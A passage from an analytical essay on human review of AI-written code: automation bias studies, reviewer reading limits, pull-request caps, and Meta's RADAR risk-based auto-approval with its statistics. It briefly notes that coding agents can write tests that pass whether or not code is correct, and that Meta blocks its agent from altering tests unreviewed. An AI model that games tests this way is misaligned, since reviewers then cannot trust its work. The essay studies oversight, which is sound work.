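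In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka had 80 students respond to 100 events on the gauges and map of a simple flight simulator. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The aid failed to announce six events, and students with it missed 2.44 of those on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave wrong instructions six times. Students followed 3.92 of these on average, although the experimenters had told them that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

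Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with about 84 for those without it. The aid helped on the many events it got right and made people worse on the few it got wrong. That is a good result for a company that only counts total errors, but a bad one if the company keeps human reviewers specifically to catch the aid's mistakes.

The total of 943 in Anthropic's experiment depends on the assumption that testers would have behaved the same with the classifier running. Skitka's result suggests that some would have relied on the classifier and looked less closely, so they might have missed even the six commands it allowed.

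Skitka's second experiment tested four remedies with 144 students, and none significantly reduced the number of events people missed when the aid didn't announce them. Some students worked in pairs, some were told they must verify the aid's advice, some learned about automation bias beforehand, and half saw the word "Verify" beside every recommendation. The second person in each pair also had 75 multiplication problems to do, which is perhaps similar to reviewing a colleague's code between other tasks.

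*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier studies, concluded that people monitor automation poorly when other work competes for their attention. It found this in both experts and beginners, and simple practice did not overcome it. The finding may apply to approving agents' proposals, because permission prompts nearly always arrive in the middle of other work.

Making people answer for the result may not make them check more carefully. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance in simulated flights. Pilots who said they felt accountable, however, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. This was an after-the-fact comparison, so it may only mean that conscientious pilots both feel responsible and check their instruments.

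A later experiment found more benefit from accountability. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less accurate aid made more errors, but the difference disappeared among students held accountable.

The evidence on accountability is mixed, and the pilot study gives little reason to think that recording an approver's name will make them read the code.

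### How fast people can read code

Time limits don't explain the results for permission prompts, because anyone can read a one-line command in a few seconds. They matter much more for diffs. Programmers often quote a limit of 200 to 400 lines in a single review, which comes from a study at Cisco, the network equipment company. They sometimes quote it as if it were a reading speed.

AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* summarises a ten-month study, ending in May 2006, in which 50 developers carried out 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines of code. Reviewers found far fewer defects per thousand lines once a review exceeded 200 lines, and the article gives 400 as the absolute maximum. It also recommends reading fewer than 300 to 500 lines an hour, for no more than 60 to 90 minutes at a time. According to the article, a reviewer who goes faster than 1,000 lines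 an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

These limits are less firm than their popularity suggests. Like Bacchelli and Bird's study, the Cisco study counted only the defects that reviewers found, and longer changes may have had fewer defects per line to find, for instance because they included copied or routine code. Reviewers also chose their own pace, and some may have gone quickly because the code was easy. The 3.2 million lines averaged 1,280 per review, more than three times the recommended maximum. Either a few enormous reviews raised the average, or Cisco's developers often reviewed far more code at once than the study recommends.

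Smart Bear, which ran the study, sold the review software that Cisco's developers used. Conley, who discussed the study on his blog, thought it read a bit like a sales pitch. In a review of Smart Bear's book, the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's noted a "tremendous variability" in reading rates and said that reading about 300 lines an hour or less gave the best results.

Even so, nothing in the study suggests that people can read code carefully at several times these speeds. At 400 lines an hour, a reviewer with 90 minutes a day can read 600 lines. That is about ten pull requests of 61 lines, the recent median at the company He and colleagues studied, but less than one of 770 lines, the average Bodkin and colleagues found for reviewed AI-assisted pull requests in June 2026.

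## Can the load on reviewers be cut instead?

If a reviewer can read only about 600 lines of code properly in a day, one answer is to send her less. Ronacher (2026) argues in *The Final Bottleneck* that when work arrives faster than people can finish it, the backlog keeps growing, so a team has to slow the arrivals or turn some of them away. Leaving more proposals open doesn't help, because the shared code changes until nobody can merge the old ones, and by then the people who wrote them may have lost interest.

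Ronacher, an open-source developer, also describes what might happen if teams don't slow down. Agents would turn customers' complaints into changes, other agents would review them, and people would approve the results in the morning without really looking at them. He objects that machines can't carry responsibility, so some person has to understand what they produce. As long as he answers for the code, he expects to remain the bottleneck. He doesn't claim to know whether anyone could make a system without that human understanding work.

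### Turning proposals away

Almost anyone can send a proposal to an open-source project, so these projects have tried the bluntest limits. In January 2026 tldraw, which makes an online whiteboard, announced that it would automatically close every pull request from outsiders. In *Stay away from my trash!*, Ruiz (2026) blamed an influx of low-quality AI submissions, though he writes code with AI himself and tldraw already accepted AI-written changes. According to AlternativeTo's *tldraw pauses external contributions*, the rule was to last until GitHub gave projects better control over who can contribute.

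Mario Zechner, who created the coding agent Pi, built a milder version after reading tldraw's post. A record of the session on Traces shows that he began with a list of people whose PRs Pi had already merged. He thought an established project might manage without outside code, but a new one learns something from who contributes. People not on the list had to describe the proposed work in a short issue (a message on the project's tracker) before Pi would admit a PR. AI Engineer, which publishes profiles of conference speakers, adds that a human had to write the issue. Zechner has also closed the tracker to unapproved contributors for days at a time. In *Pi Monorepo*, Zechner (2026) announced one such pause, from 2 to 13 April, so that he could focus on reworking the program's internals.

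Ronacher later published figures on how the filter works. Zechner had by then taken Pi to Earendil, where Ronacher works, so Ronacher was no longer an outsider (Zechner, 2026, *I've sold out*). Over 90 days, people outside the company opened 3,145 issues and PRs, about 35 a day. The tracker automatically closed 2,504 of them because the people who opened them weren't on the approved list. Ronacher reports that maintainers reopened 17%. The figure is 26% if it also counts issues that a later code change refers to.

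If nobody had checked the submissions that Pi's filter closed by default, the project would have lost roughly 650 that its maintainers wanted, a quarter of those closed. According to the front page of Pi's repository, the maintainers go through the closed issues every day. They still sort what comes in, but they no longer have to answer every submission, and any that nobody picks up stay closed.

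GitHub has since built limits into its website. In February 2026 it let projects turn PRs off or restrict them to collaborators (CodeRabbit, *GitHub gives maintainers a throttle for the AI pull request*). In June it introduced a cap on how many PRs an outsider may have open in a project at one time (GitHub, *Limit open pull requests for users without write access*, 2026). Since August, organisations have been able to set one cap for all their projects (GitHub, *Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026). An agent's PRs count toward the limit of the person using it. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust.

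The cap partly replaces a filter that projects used to get automatically. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) explains that contributing by mailing list once took enough effort to put off people with little interest in the project, along with some whom the project would have welcomed. With only a few PRs allowed at once, a contributor again has to decide which changes deserve someone's time. A maintainer of AutoGPT, an agent project, says in GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* that the cap has made his team want to review PRs again. GitHub chose that quotation to promote its own feature and gives no figures on whether queues have shortened.

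OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant, shows how many pull requests (PRs) a cap might have to hold back. The project began in November 2025 and, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), has grown faster than any other in the site's history. *A statistical study of PRs opened on openclaw/openclaw* (Bathija, 2026) reports that the project received two PRs a week in December and 3,400 a week by February. One contributor sent 106 in a day, typically three seconds apart. The share that maintainers merged fell from about 48% to under 9.3%. Bathija works for Greptile, which sells AI code review, and the 48% must be based on very few PRs. But even 9% of 3,400 is about 300 merged PRs a week, so the maintainers were accepting far more than before while rejecting or leaving most of what arrived.

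A cap of five would have stopped most of the 106 PRs. It would do little against 3,400 people with one PR each, and GitHub concedes that it doesn't stop someone from sending PRs to hundreds of projects. Because the cap counts PRs rather than lines, a contributor who can open only one more also has a reason to combine two changes in it.

GitHub's cap doesn't apply to people who can already write to a project's code, including most of a company's own developers, so a company would have to set its own limit. The team from earlier has twenty reviewers who can read 120 changes a day, while their agents produce 360. If the manager allows only 120 new PRs a day, people can read everything at the usual pace and no queue forms. A team that insists on reading everything would never have merged the other 240 changes anyway, so the cap reduces output only in comparison with a team that merges changes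 unread.

How much the team loses depends on the value of those 240 changes. Developers would presumably submit the most useful changes first, so the team would lose less than two thirds of the value. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites data that suggest the loss would be small. GitClear, which analyses developers' output, found that daily AI users produced about four times as much code as non-users, but were only about 12% more productive than they had been a year earlier. Osmani interprets this as four times the code for a tenth more value. However, the two figures have different baselines, and daily users may have been writing much more code than non-users before they had AI.

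Even if a cap makes sense for a team, its managers may not accept one while competitors merge everything. The company that He and colleagues studied instead rewarded volume, with a target for merged PRs. An engineer elsewhere told Newman and colleagues about a similar expectation of three merged PRs a week. Some companies do accept narrower limits. Meta, for example, caps how many changes its system can merge automatically each day.

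### Making the submitter do more

A team can also keep the number of proposals the same but require each one to be easier to review. Osmani advises reviewers to refuse any change that lacks a statement of its purpose, test results or proof that somebody ran it. Whoever instructed the agent can state the purpose in a minute, but a reviewer may need much longer to work it out from the code.

Many reviewers already set such conditions. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people in 31 countries with code review experience, most of whom had reviewed more than 20 AI-written PRs. About 78% said more PRs needed review than before. Before starting on an AI-written PR, 67% said they required passing tests, 57% a clear description and 42% evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Only 19% applied the same criteria regardless of who or what wrote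 the PR.

Respondents were most likely to postpone or skip an AI-written PR when its description was vague and generic (65%). About half did so when a PR was very large and the author hadn't divided it up, or when it changed the program's behaviour without adding tests. Rahman and colleagues call the work such PRs leave to reviewers "reviewability debt". One respondent's example was a change that saves its author ten minutes but takes an hour to review.

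Passing tests was often not enough for these reviewers. Shown a refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, 52% said they would probably accept it without further explanation if a person had written it and it passed its tests, compared with 20% if an AI had written it. The question about AI always came second and asked specifically about human explanation, so Rahman and colleagues treat the gap as an upper limit on the effect of authorship. Their respondents were volunteers, recruited partly through projects with known agent activity and partly through LinkedIn, and may care more about the problem than most reviewers do.

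Newman and colleagues asked which remedies had helped at a single multinational software company. They interviewed 24 developers, most with heavy review loads, and then emailed a survey to 28,130 people who had recently commented on code. They received 2,590 usable responses in July and August 2026, about 9% of those invited. Each respondent saw only some of the questions. For the table below, about 640 people marked the strategies they had used or seen in use and picked the two most helpful. The last column divides the third by the second, because people could pick only strategies they knew.

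| Strategy | Used or seen | Picked as one of the two most helpful | Picked, as a share of those who knew it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own PR before submitting it | 41% | 27% | 66% |
| Authors explain their intent and decisions | 36% | 26% | 72% |
| Document unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% | 48% |
| Managers encourage or reward review | 27% | 16% | 59% |
| PRs must be ready to merge before review | 41% | 15% | 37% |
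| Block PRs that are too large or complex | 18% | 11% | 61% |
| Assign more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% | 35% |
| Training or sessions for sharing knowledge | 12% | 10% | 83% |

Self-review and explained intent do well on both measures. Training is near the bottom of the published ranking but comes first once its rarity is taken into account. That ratio is rough, because someone who knew only two strategies would have picked both. Adding reviewers or hours was fairly common but seldom a favourite. In a separate question about strategies that use AI, the highest-ranked was having authors run an AI review before asking for a human one.

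These rankings record what developers at one company believe has helped. Newman and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure whether any strategy reduced reviewing time or the number of faults that got through.

An author can also hand most of these duties to the agent that wrote the code. Newman and colleagues' survey contains a sign that this is happening. 47% of respondents said they saw PR descriptions without the context they needed less often than before AI, while 20% said they saw them more often. Yet 49% said they now found more often that the author couldn't explain or justify a change, while 26% said they found this less often. Apparently, descriptions have improved but authors understand their own changes less well. A good description is now weaker evidence that its author has thought about the change, because an agent can write one in seconds.

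Tests have a similar weakness, since an agent can write tests that pass whether or not the code is right. OpenClaw asks contributors for an AI review run on their own computer, passing tests, and, for visual changes, before-and-after screenshots, but an agent could probably gather all of this evidence.

Rahman and colleagues' respondents put more trust in how a contributor behaves during the review. About 82% gave great weight to a professional response to the first comments on a newcomer's AI-written PR, compared with 23% for an active GitHub profile. The researchers argue that it is hard to respond well without understanding the change, but that seems doubtful when an author can paste the reviewer's comment into the agent and send back its answer. One engineer told Newman and colleagues that he had ended up trying to coach an AI this way, with the author only passing messages along. Pi's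 rules are stricter. Shen reports that the project closes a PR outright if its author doesn't understand the code, but someone still has to check whether the author does.

Some of an author's duties help the reviewer no matter who performs them. If an AI review removes ten mistakes before submission, the reviewer has ten fewer to find, even if the author never looked at them. Genuine screenshots of the repaired page also help. The author's own check helps most when he reads the change, because then at least one person understands it before it reaches a colleague.

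Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of agent-written PRs in public GitHub projects that were merged without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the usual level for human-written PRs. But for 40% of agent-written PRs, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent. Agent-written PRs receive independent review more often than human-written ones if that developer counts as a reviewer, and less often if he counts as the author. He resembles a reviewer in that he reads code he didn't write, but any misunderstanding behind his instruction to the agent may also affect his review.

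Requiring more explanation can also give reviewers more to read. Ronacher has asked people who report problems with Pi to write less and to give the command they ran, what they expected, what happened instead and the exact error (quoted in Willison, 2026). Agents tend to add confident guesses about the cause, which maintainers then have to check as well.

### Reviewing the plan instead of the code

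Reviewers can also spend less time on individual lines and more on whether a change is a good idea. At Newman and colleagues' company, 71% of respondents agreed that their reviewing had moved toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Only 322 people answered this question, and all had worked as developers before colleagues used AI to write code.

Interviewees gave two different reasons for the change. Some said that AI now fixes small mistakes before they look, so they can think about design. Others were short of time and had to choose what to look at. This pressure seems real, since 47% of survey respondents said their reviews were more often less thorough than they wanted, while 19% said this happened less often. Some of what people describe as higher-level review may therefore be skimming.

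The shift hasn't relieved the overload either. Of the respondents, 62% found it difficult to keep up with the volume of reviews and 18% disagreed, while 56% found it harder than before AI and 22% found it easier. Using AI to review wasn't associated with less difficulty on any of the four measures that Newman and colleagues tried. People who had used it reported slightly more difficulty, probably because people with too much to review are the most likely to try it. Still, most respondents thought AI had made their reviewing better (78%) and faster (68%). Reviewing could be faster and still harder to keep up with if volume grew faster than the time saved, but a survey taken at one moment can't show whether that happened.

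Approving a plan before the agent writes any code would take this further. The twenty reviewers in the example have 1,800 minutes a day between them. At five minutes per plan, they could read all 360, though they would have no time left for the code. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, which is some reason to think that people would read them.

Practice at the company seems to be moving the other way. Some 44% of respondents said that authors now discuss design with them less in advance, and 20% disagreed. Interviewees said it had become quicker to have AI build a prototype and look at that. This may be reasonable, because a working page might reveal a bad idea sooner than a document would, and an agent can easily redo the work. But the reviewer then receives the design and the code together. One engineering manager therefore asks his team to submit a plan with each change,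 covering the design and the reasons for it, and to keep the plan alongside the code.

Osmani describes a developer who has gone much further. Kun Chen, a former senior engineer at Meta, works alone, runs 20 to 30 agents at once and submits about 40 PRs a day. He writes detailed plans, lets agents work on them for hours and has largely stopped reading the code. An automatic gate he built checks each change before it merges, and he steps in when an agent gets stuck. Osmani considers this reasonable for someone with no large team and no old system to maintain, but warns teams with many users against copying it.

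A good plan doesn't show that the code follows it, or that following it does no harm elsewhere. In the online shop, a plan would have shown that the agent meant to change the page for staff instead of the one for customers. It wouldn't have shown the missing order, because the faulty version, like a correct one, splits the page into batches of fifty, newest first. An engineer told Newman and colleagues about a real case where an AI-written change fixed the intended problem but would have introduced a new fault in the way people view their mail 99% of the time. The team realised this only after the change had gone in.

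A person or a tool therefore still has to compare the code with the plan. If people do it, they still have to read the diffs, though perhaps a little faster because they know what to expect. Tests or an AI reviewer can do part of the comparison, but someone has to specify what to check, and a plan for the order-history page probably wouldn't mention the fifty-first order.

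## Can people read only the riskiest changes?

Even with a good plan, somebody or something has to check the code. The twenty reviewers have time for only 120 of the 360 changes that arrive each day, but they can choose which 120 to read. Risk-tiered review makes that choice by rule. People read the risky changes, and the others go through on automatic checks. Bhati suggests, for example, that a high-risk change might need security checks, review by the code's owner and a trial on a small share of users, while a documentation change needs far less.

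Reviewers left to themselves don't reliably focus on the riskiest changes. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) studied PRs that change both an application and the infrastructure that runs it, where a mistake can stop the whole service. Reviewers did not consistently scrutinize agents' PRs of this kind as much as human ones. Among all PRs from contributors without permission to change the code directly, 63.6% of agents' PRs got an outside review, compared with 82.7% of human PRs.

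### How Meta's system sorts changes

In May 2026, Adams and colleagues described RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), the system Meta built to approve and merge low-risk diffs without a human reviewer. A diff that fails any of RADAR's steps goes to a person.

RADAR first separates diffs written by people from diffs written by bots, then sorts the bot diffs by source. Some come from codemods, programs that make the same kind of edit across many files. If a codemod follows fixed rules, people approve it once and its diffs skip both the risk score and the AI review. If a language model writes the edits, each diff goes through both. Other diffs come from RACER, an agent for routine jobs such as deleting unused code. RACER works from runbooks, stored prompts that each cover one type of change.

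Over the previous 60 days, each runbook must have caused no production incidents, had few reverts and few rejections by people, and landed enough diffs to judge it by. Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or that target sensitive areas. It also excludes runbooks with words such as "test" in their names, so that RACER can't change tests without a person reviewing the change.

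RADAR then filters out diffs that touch open-source code, code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (an American law on financial reporting) or code that needs additional reviews.

The remaining diffs get a Diff Risk Score, a model's estimate of how likely each one is to cause a production incident. Meta expresses its thresholds as percentiles, so a P20 threshold admits only the 20% of diffs with the lowest scores.

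| Source of the diff | Default risk threshold | Does AI review each diff? | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codemod with fixed rules | None | No | People approve the codemod once |
| Codemod that uses a language model | P20 | Yes | People check its configuration |
| RACER runbook on the approved list | P50 | Yes | 60-day record; cap of up to 2,000 diffs a day |
| Other RACER runbook | P20 | Yes | 60-day record; lower daily cap |
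| Human author | P5 | Yes | Eligible role, and a team on call for problems |

People face a stricter threshold than bots, probably because a bot following a runbook for deleting unused code does little else, while a person's diff could contain any kind of change.

Next, an AI reviewer reads the code and sorts each change into safe types, such as formatting or added tests, or risky ones, such as logic errors and security holes. It approves a diff only if every change is a safe type and it rates its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. The diff must also pass automatic validation, including the project's tests. An approved diff written by a bot then waits for a period that Meta can adjust, and a person can still reject it during that time. Adams and colleagues don't report how often people reject these diffs.

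If a human author's diff passes, they can merge it immediately and have a colleague read it afterwards. If the diff also meets stricter criteria, nobody has to read it.

### How many harmful changes a risk score finds

To explain the score, Adams and colleagues give the example of flagging 10% of diffs and catching 60% of those that would cause incidents. Suppose Meta's developers and agents submit 100,000 diffs, of which 100 would cause incidents. People read the 10,000 flagged diffs, and 60 of these, about one in 167, would cause incidents. The other 40 are among the 90,000 diffs that nobody reads.

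This is a much better use of reviewers' time than reading 10,000 diffs at random, which would include only about 10 harmful ones. But "catching" a diff here only means sending it to a person, so if reviewers miss half of the harmful diffs they read, 70 of the 100 still take effect.

In Meta's published test, the score found fewer than 60%. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, trained several models on diffs from 2022 and early 2023, then tested them on 181,052 later diffs, 305 of which had caused severe incidents. The best model was a language model further trained on past diffs and their outcomes. The counts in this table are calculated from the percentages the paper reports for that model.

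| Share of diffs flagged | Harmful diffs flagged | Harmful diffs left unflagged | Flagged diffs per harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 (26.2%) | 225 | 113 |
| 10% | 129 (42.3%) | 176 | 140 |
| 50% | 270 (88.5%) | 35 | 335 |

If people had read only the riskiest 10% of diffs, they would have missed most of the harmful ones. Even the safest half, which a P50 threshold lets through to the AI reviewer, contained 35 harmful diffs. The 60% figure may refer to a newer model or may only be an illustration. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes using LLM-Based Prediction Models* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026), also from Meta, still cites the figure of just over 40%.

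Amazon's Prime Video got better results with a different method. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of it on 2,980 code changes, 149 of which had triggered incidents. The best model flagged 79% of those 149, and 93% of its flags were correct, so people would have needed to read only about 4% of all changes. A second model flagged 83%, with more false alarms.

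Part of this difference probably comes from the tests. About 5% of Prime Video's changes were harmful, compared with 0.17% of Meta's, which makes Prime Video's harmful changes easier to pick out. Kurup and colleagues also used cross-validation, which usually means that a model is trained on some changes made after the ones it is tested on. Abreu and colleagues tested their models only on changes made after the training data, which is how a company would have to use the score. Even on the more favourable test, Kurup and colleagues' models missed about a fifth of the harmful changes. They are intended to flag changes for people to review, not to approve the rest.

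They also found that asking a general-purpose model to pick out the harmful changes doesn't work well. Given six labelled examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 78% of the harmful changes, but only 16% of its flags were correct, so a team using it would spend about five sixths of its review time on false alarms.

Reviewers can save more time by reading only parts of a flagged diff. Liu and colleagues highlight the two blocks of changed lines that most influenced the risk model. These blocks made up 26% of the changed lines on average and included the lines that caused the incident 54% of the time. The riskiest 10% of diffs include 42% of those that cause incidents. If the 54% rate also held for this group, people who read only the highlights would see the harmful lines in about 23% of all incident-causing diffs.

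### What selection does to the safety figures

RADAR reviewed 535,290 diffs and landed 331,720 of them, eventually reviewing up to 25,000 a day. Adams and colleagues report that the diffs it reviewed had one third the revert rate and one fiftieth the production incident rate of other diffs.

RADAR selects diffs for low risk before it lands them, so this doesn't show that automatic review is safer than human review. Abreu and colleagues' test suggests how large the effect of selection alone can be. The half of the diffs with the lowest risk scores had 35 incidents, about an eighth as many as the 270 in the other half. Meta's normal process included peer review for both halves. RADAR's other filters remove more of the risky diffs, so selection could explain the whole difference between the diffs RADAR landed and those people reviewed.

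RADAR's rates are also calculated per diff reviewed, including about 204,000 diffs that it didn't land. A diff that never lands can't be reverted or cause an incident. If none of those diffs had landed by another route, RADAR's revert rate per landed diff would be about half that of other diffs instead of a third, and its incident rate would be about one thirty-first. Some of them presumably landed after a person approved them, so the right correction is probably smaller.

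According to a footnote, experts at Meta examined the incidents and apparently judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. If they were right, having RADAR skip human review made no difference in those cases. But Adams and colleagues don't say how many incidents there were or how the experts decided, and once a fault is known, it's hard to judge whether a reviewer would have noticed it.

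They also report that RADAR's median time from publishing a diff to closing it was "over 330%" lower than with human review. This can't be literally right, because a 100% drop would bring the time to zero. They may mean that human-reviewed diffs took 330% longer, in which case RADAR's median was about 77% lower.

A fair test would send a random half of the diffs that qualify for automatic landing to human reviewers. Vercel, a company that hosts websites, came closer to this than Meta did. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes a language model that labels each PR as high or low risk. Changes to payments or security count as high risk and still need a person's approval, while low-risk PRs can merge without it. None of the 671 low-risk PRs that skipped review was later reverted, compared with 2 of the 513 that people reviewed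 voluntarily.

Because both groups were low risk, this comparison avoids the main problem with Meta's. But nobody assigned the PRs at random, and engineers may have asked for review when they felt unsure of a change. There were also only two reverts, and if review made no difference to the revert rate, both would still fall in the reviewed group about one time in five. Phamous and colleagues calculate that the true rate for unreviewed PRs could be as high as 0.6%, above the 0.39% in the reviewed group.

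Vercel's figures on the risky PRs are more encouraging. Reviewers went from 13 PRs a week to just over 5. The first review of a large high-risk PR came after 9 hours instead of 24.7, and the share of reviews of high-risk PRs that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. The label may have prompted some of those comments, but the changes are what we should see if reviewers spend the time they save on the PRs that need it. Reviewers still rubber-stamped about 12% of high-risk PRs, the same as before. The only rollback linked to an incident came from a PR that the model had labelled high risk and a person had approved.

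### Whether past incidents predict agents' faults

Developers probably wrote most of the 2022 and 2023 diffs that Abreu and colleagues used, since coding agents were not yet common. A score trained on those diffs is useful for agents' work only if agents and developers make mistakes in similar places.

Two more studies suggest that agents' code is no worse than people's on average. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bugs back to the commits that introduced them and found slightly fewer such commits in agents' PRs than in human ones. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers reverted Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human commits. But a risk score has to rank diffs correctly, and agents could make different mistakes from people even if their overall fault rate is the same. *Not All Agents Are Equal* found that,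 on several measures, quality differed more among agents than between agents and people, so a score that works for one agent may work badly for another.

Some of the inputs may also be less informative when the author is an agent. An earlier version of Meta's score measured experience by how many diffs the author had landed. An agent with thousands of landed diffs would count as highly experienced even if it starts every task with no memory of them. The newer version uses the diff's title, test plan and code. A missing test plan might suggest that a human author was careless, but an agent can easily write a full one every time.

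A more basic weakness is that the training data show which faults caused incidents despite human review. If reviewers almost always noticed when a diff removed a password check, such diffs would rarely have caused incidents, and the model could have learned to score them as safe. These faults can get through once nobody reads the diffs with low scores. RADAR's AI reviewer offers some protection because it looks for security holes directly instead of learning from past incidents.

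The 60-day record also helps because it shows a runbook's own results, but its strength as evidence depends on how many diffs the runbook has landed. A runbook that lands 10 a day will have landed 600 after 60 days. If none of them caused an incident, its true incident rate could still be as high as about five in 1,000, by the usual 95% standard. That is more than twice the average of about two in 1,000 that Liu and colleagues give for Meta. A clean record at 2,000 diffs a day would be much stronger evidence.

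After Meta approves a runbook, the runbook's human rejection rate becomes less informative, since it will probably fall simply because fewer people look at the diffs. PagerDuty's *Before AI Ships Code, Show Me the Receipts* (2026) describes the same problem. PagerDuty, which sells software for handling outages, sorts changes into fifty groups by type of work and possible impact, and records how often people approve an agent's PRs in each group without asking for revisions. It doesn't yet merge any PRs automatically. Once it does, it will start to lose approval data, so its engineers plan to have people read a sample, and they suggest sometimes returning a whole group to full review.

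A record also comes from a particular model, so if a company replaces the model behind an agent, the previous 60 days may be a poor guide to the next 60. Ona, which sells coding agents, treats a change of model as a material change to the approval policy, requiring a senior manager's agreement. The conditions that Adams and colleagues list for RACER runbooks don't include restarting the record when the model changes.

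### Small changes that add up

RADAR evaluates each diff separately. Suppose agents make thirty small changes to the online shop's order-history page over a few months, and each adds a tenth of a second to its loading time. None of them would cause an incident or deserve a high risk score. Together they add three seconds to the loading time of a page that the developer had asked the first agent to speed up. Daily caps limit how quickly this can happen, but a runbook that lands 2,000 diffs a day could still land 120,000 in 60 days.

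*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 agents on 36 programming problems to see whether their code gets worse over many steps. In each problem, an agent first writes a program and then repeatedly extends its own code to meet new requirements. One measure was "structural erosion", or how far the program's logic is concentrated in a few complicated functions. Each function's weight is its complexity (the number of separate paths through it) multiplied by the square root of its length in lines. Erosion is the share of the total weight that belongs to functions with a complexity above 10.

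For example, a 100-line function with a complexity of 20 scores 20 × 10 = 200. Ten functions of 25 lines, each with a complexity of 4, score 20 each, for a total of 200. Erosion is therefore 50%. If the agent then adds ten more paths to the long function instead of writing a new one, erosion rises to at least 60%.

Erosion rose in 77% of the runs. The agents' code was about twice as eroded as the code in 473 open-source Python projects, and it got worse more often. Instructions to write clean code lowered erosion at the start but didn't slow its growth. Nobody reviewed or tidied the code between steps, so the experiment shows what might happen to changes that people don't read, but not what happens in a well-maintained project.

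Evidence from real projects is mixed. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) compared 74 Java projects that had started using agents with 77 similar ones that had not. Adopting agents increased the amount of code by 12.8% but hardly changed the number of "architectural smells", such as parts of a program that depend on each other in a circle. The study followed projects for only six months after adoption, and such problems may build up more slowly. It also cites research on 806 projects that had adopted the coding tool Cursor, where complexity rose by 41%. Agents may therefore make individual functions messier well before they damage a program's overall structure.

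Rules based on size can encourage people to split their work. Stark (2026), in *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%*, explains that Ona's AI reviewer can approve a PR only if it has fewer than 1,000 changed lines and doesn't touch databases, logins or a few other sensitive areas. Engineers began writing smaller PRs, and the number merged in four weeks rose from 1,316 to 4,149 with almost the same number of people. Some of that increase may be the same work in smaller pieces. Meta's risk tool also advises people who submit large diffs to make smaller ones.

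Smaller PRs are usually easier to review, but splitting a risky project into several PRs can also bring each one under the limit. Ona doesn't let engineers classify their own PRs as low risk, but they still decide how large each one is. Size may not be a very good sign of risk. Kurup and colleagues' model did just as well without measuring how much a change added or deleted, and PagerDuty's engineers point out that one line in a billing system can matter more than a long documentation update. A company could instead score all of a month's changes to the same page as a single diff, which might reveal the three-second delay.

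### Loosening the threshold

A company that adopts risk tiers because of a backlog also has a reason to let more changes through. Meta moved RADAR's threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile. Adams and colleagues' data are too limited to support their conclusion that this increased automatic approvals without making the system less safe. They report an approval rate of 60.31% after the change but not the rate before it. Their revert and incident figures cover all 535,000 diffs together, so they can't show whether incidents became more common afterwards.

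Adams and colleagues suggest that raising the threshold can let through more low-risk diffs without a proportional rise in incidents, but Abreu and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. If Meta raised the threshold from the safest 50% to the safest 90%, it would let through 80% more diffs but five times as many harmful ones, 176 instead of 35. We should expect this from a risk score that works, because raising the threshold adds diffs that are riskier than those already let through.

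A percentile cutoff can also become looser without anyone changing it. If agents start writing riskier code and Meta recalculates the percentiles, the "safest half" will still contain half of the diffs, but those diffs will be riskier than before. A fixed limit on the estimated chance of an incident would send more diffs to people.

Some groups have gone further. One organisation within Meta set its risk threshold for bots' diffs so loosely that the score in effect no longer filters them, which leaves the decision mostly to the AI reviewer. *AI is approving our pull requests*, by the software company Intercom, mentions a goal of having AI approve more than half of the company's PRs, up from 19%. Intercom answers the worry about chasing a number by saying it wanted to remove a bottleneck that might have pushed hurried engineers to rubber-stamp reviews. It also reports that people reverted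 0.53% of AI-written backend changes and 5.39% of human-written ones, but those figures compare changes by who wrote them, so they provide little evidence about whether skipping human review is safe. None of this proves that either company lowered its standards against the evidence, but a target for automatic approvals makes doing so more tempting.

Phamous and colleagues at Vercel decided in advance to end the experiment if the revert rate passed 5.1%, three times its usual level, if rollbacks passed 7.2 a week or if engineers turned against it. The revert limit was loose for low-risk PRs, which people rarely revert. Their revert rate could have risen from about 0.4% to roughly 6% before the overall rate reached 5.1%. Vercel also set a separate limit of 1% for the PRs that skipped review, which would have revealed a problem much sooner.

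## What can reading a random sample show?

PagerDuty's engineers plan to have people read a sample of the changes that merge without review. If the sample is random, they can estimate how many of the unread changes are faulty with fairly little reading. Sampling is much worse at stopping any particular harmful change, because most changes are not in the sample.

### How many changes to read

Suppose 5% of an agent's changes are faulty. A change picked at random has a 95% chance of being sound. The chance that two are both sound is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, and the chance that n changes are all sound is 0.95 to the power n. For any fault rate p, the chance of finding at least one fault by reading n changes is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

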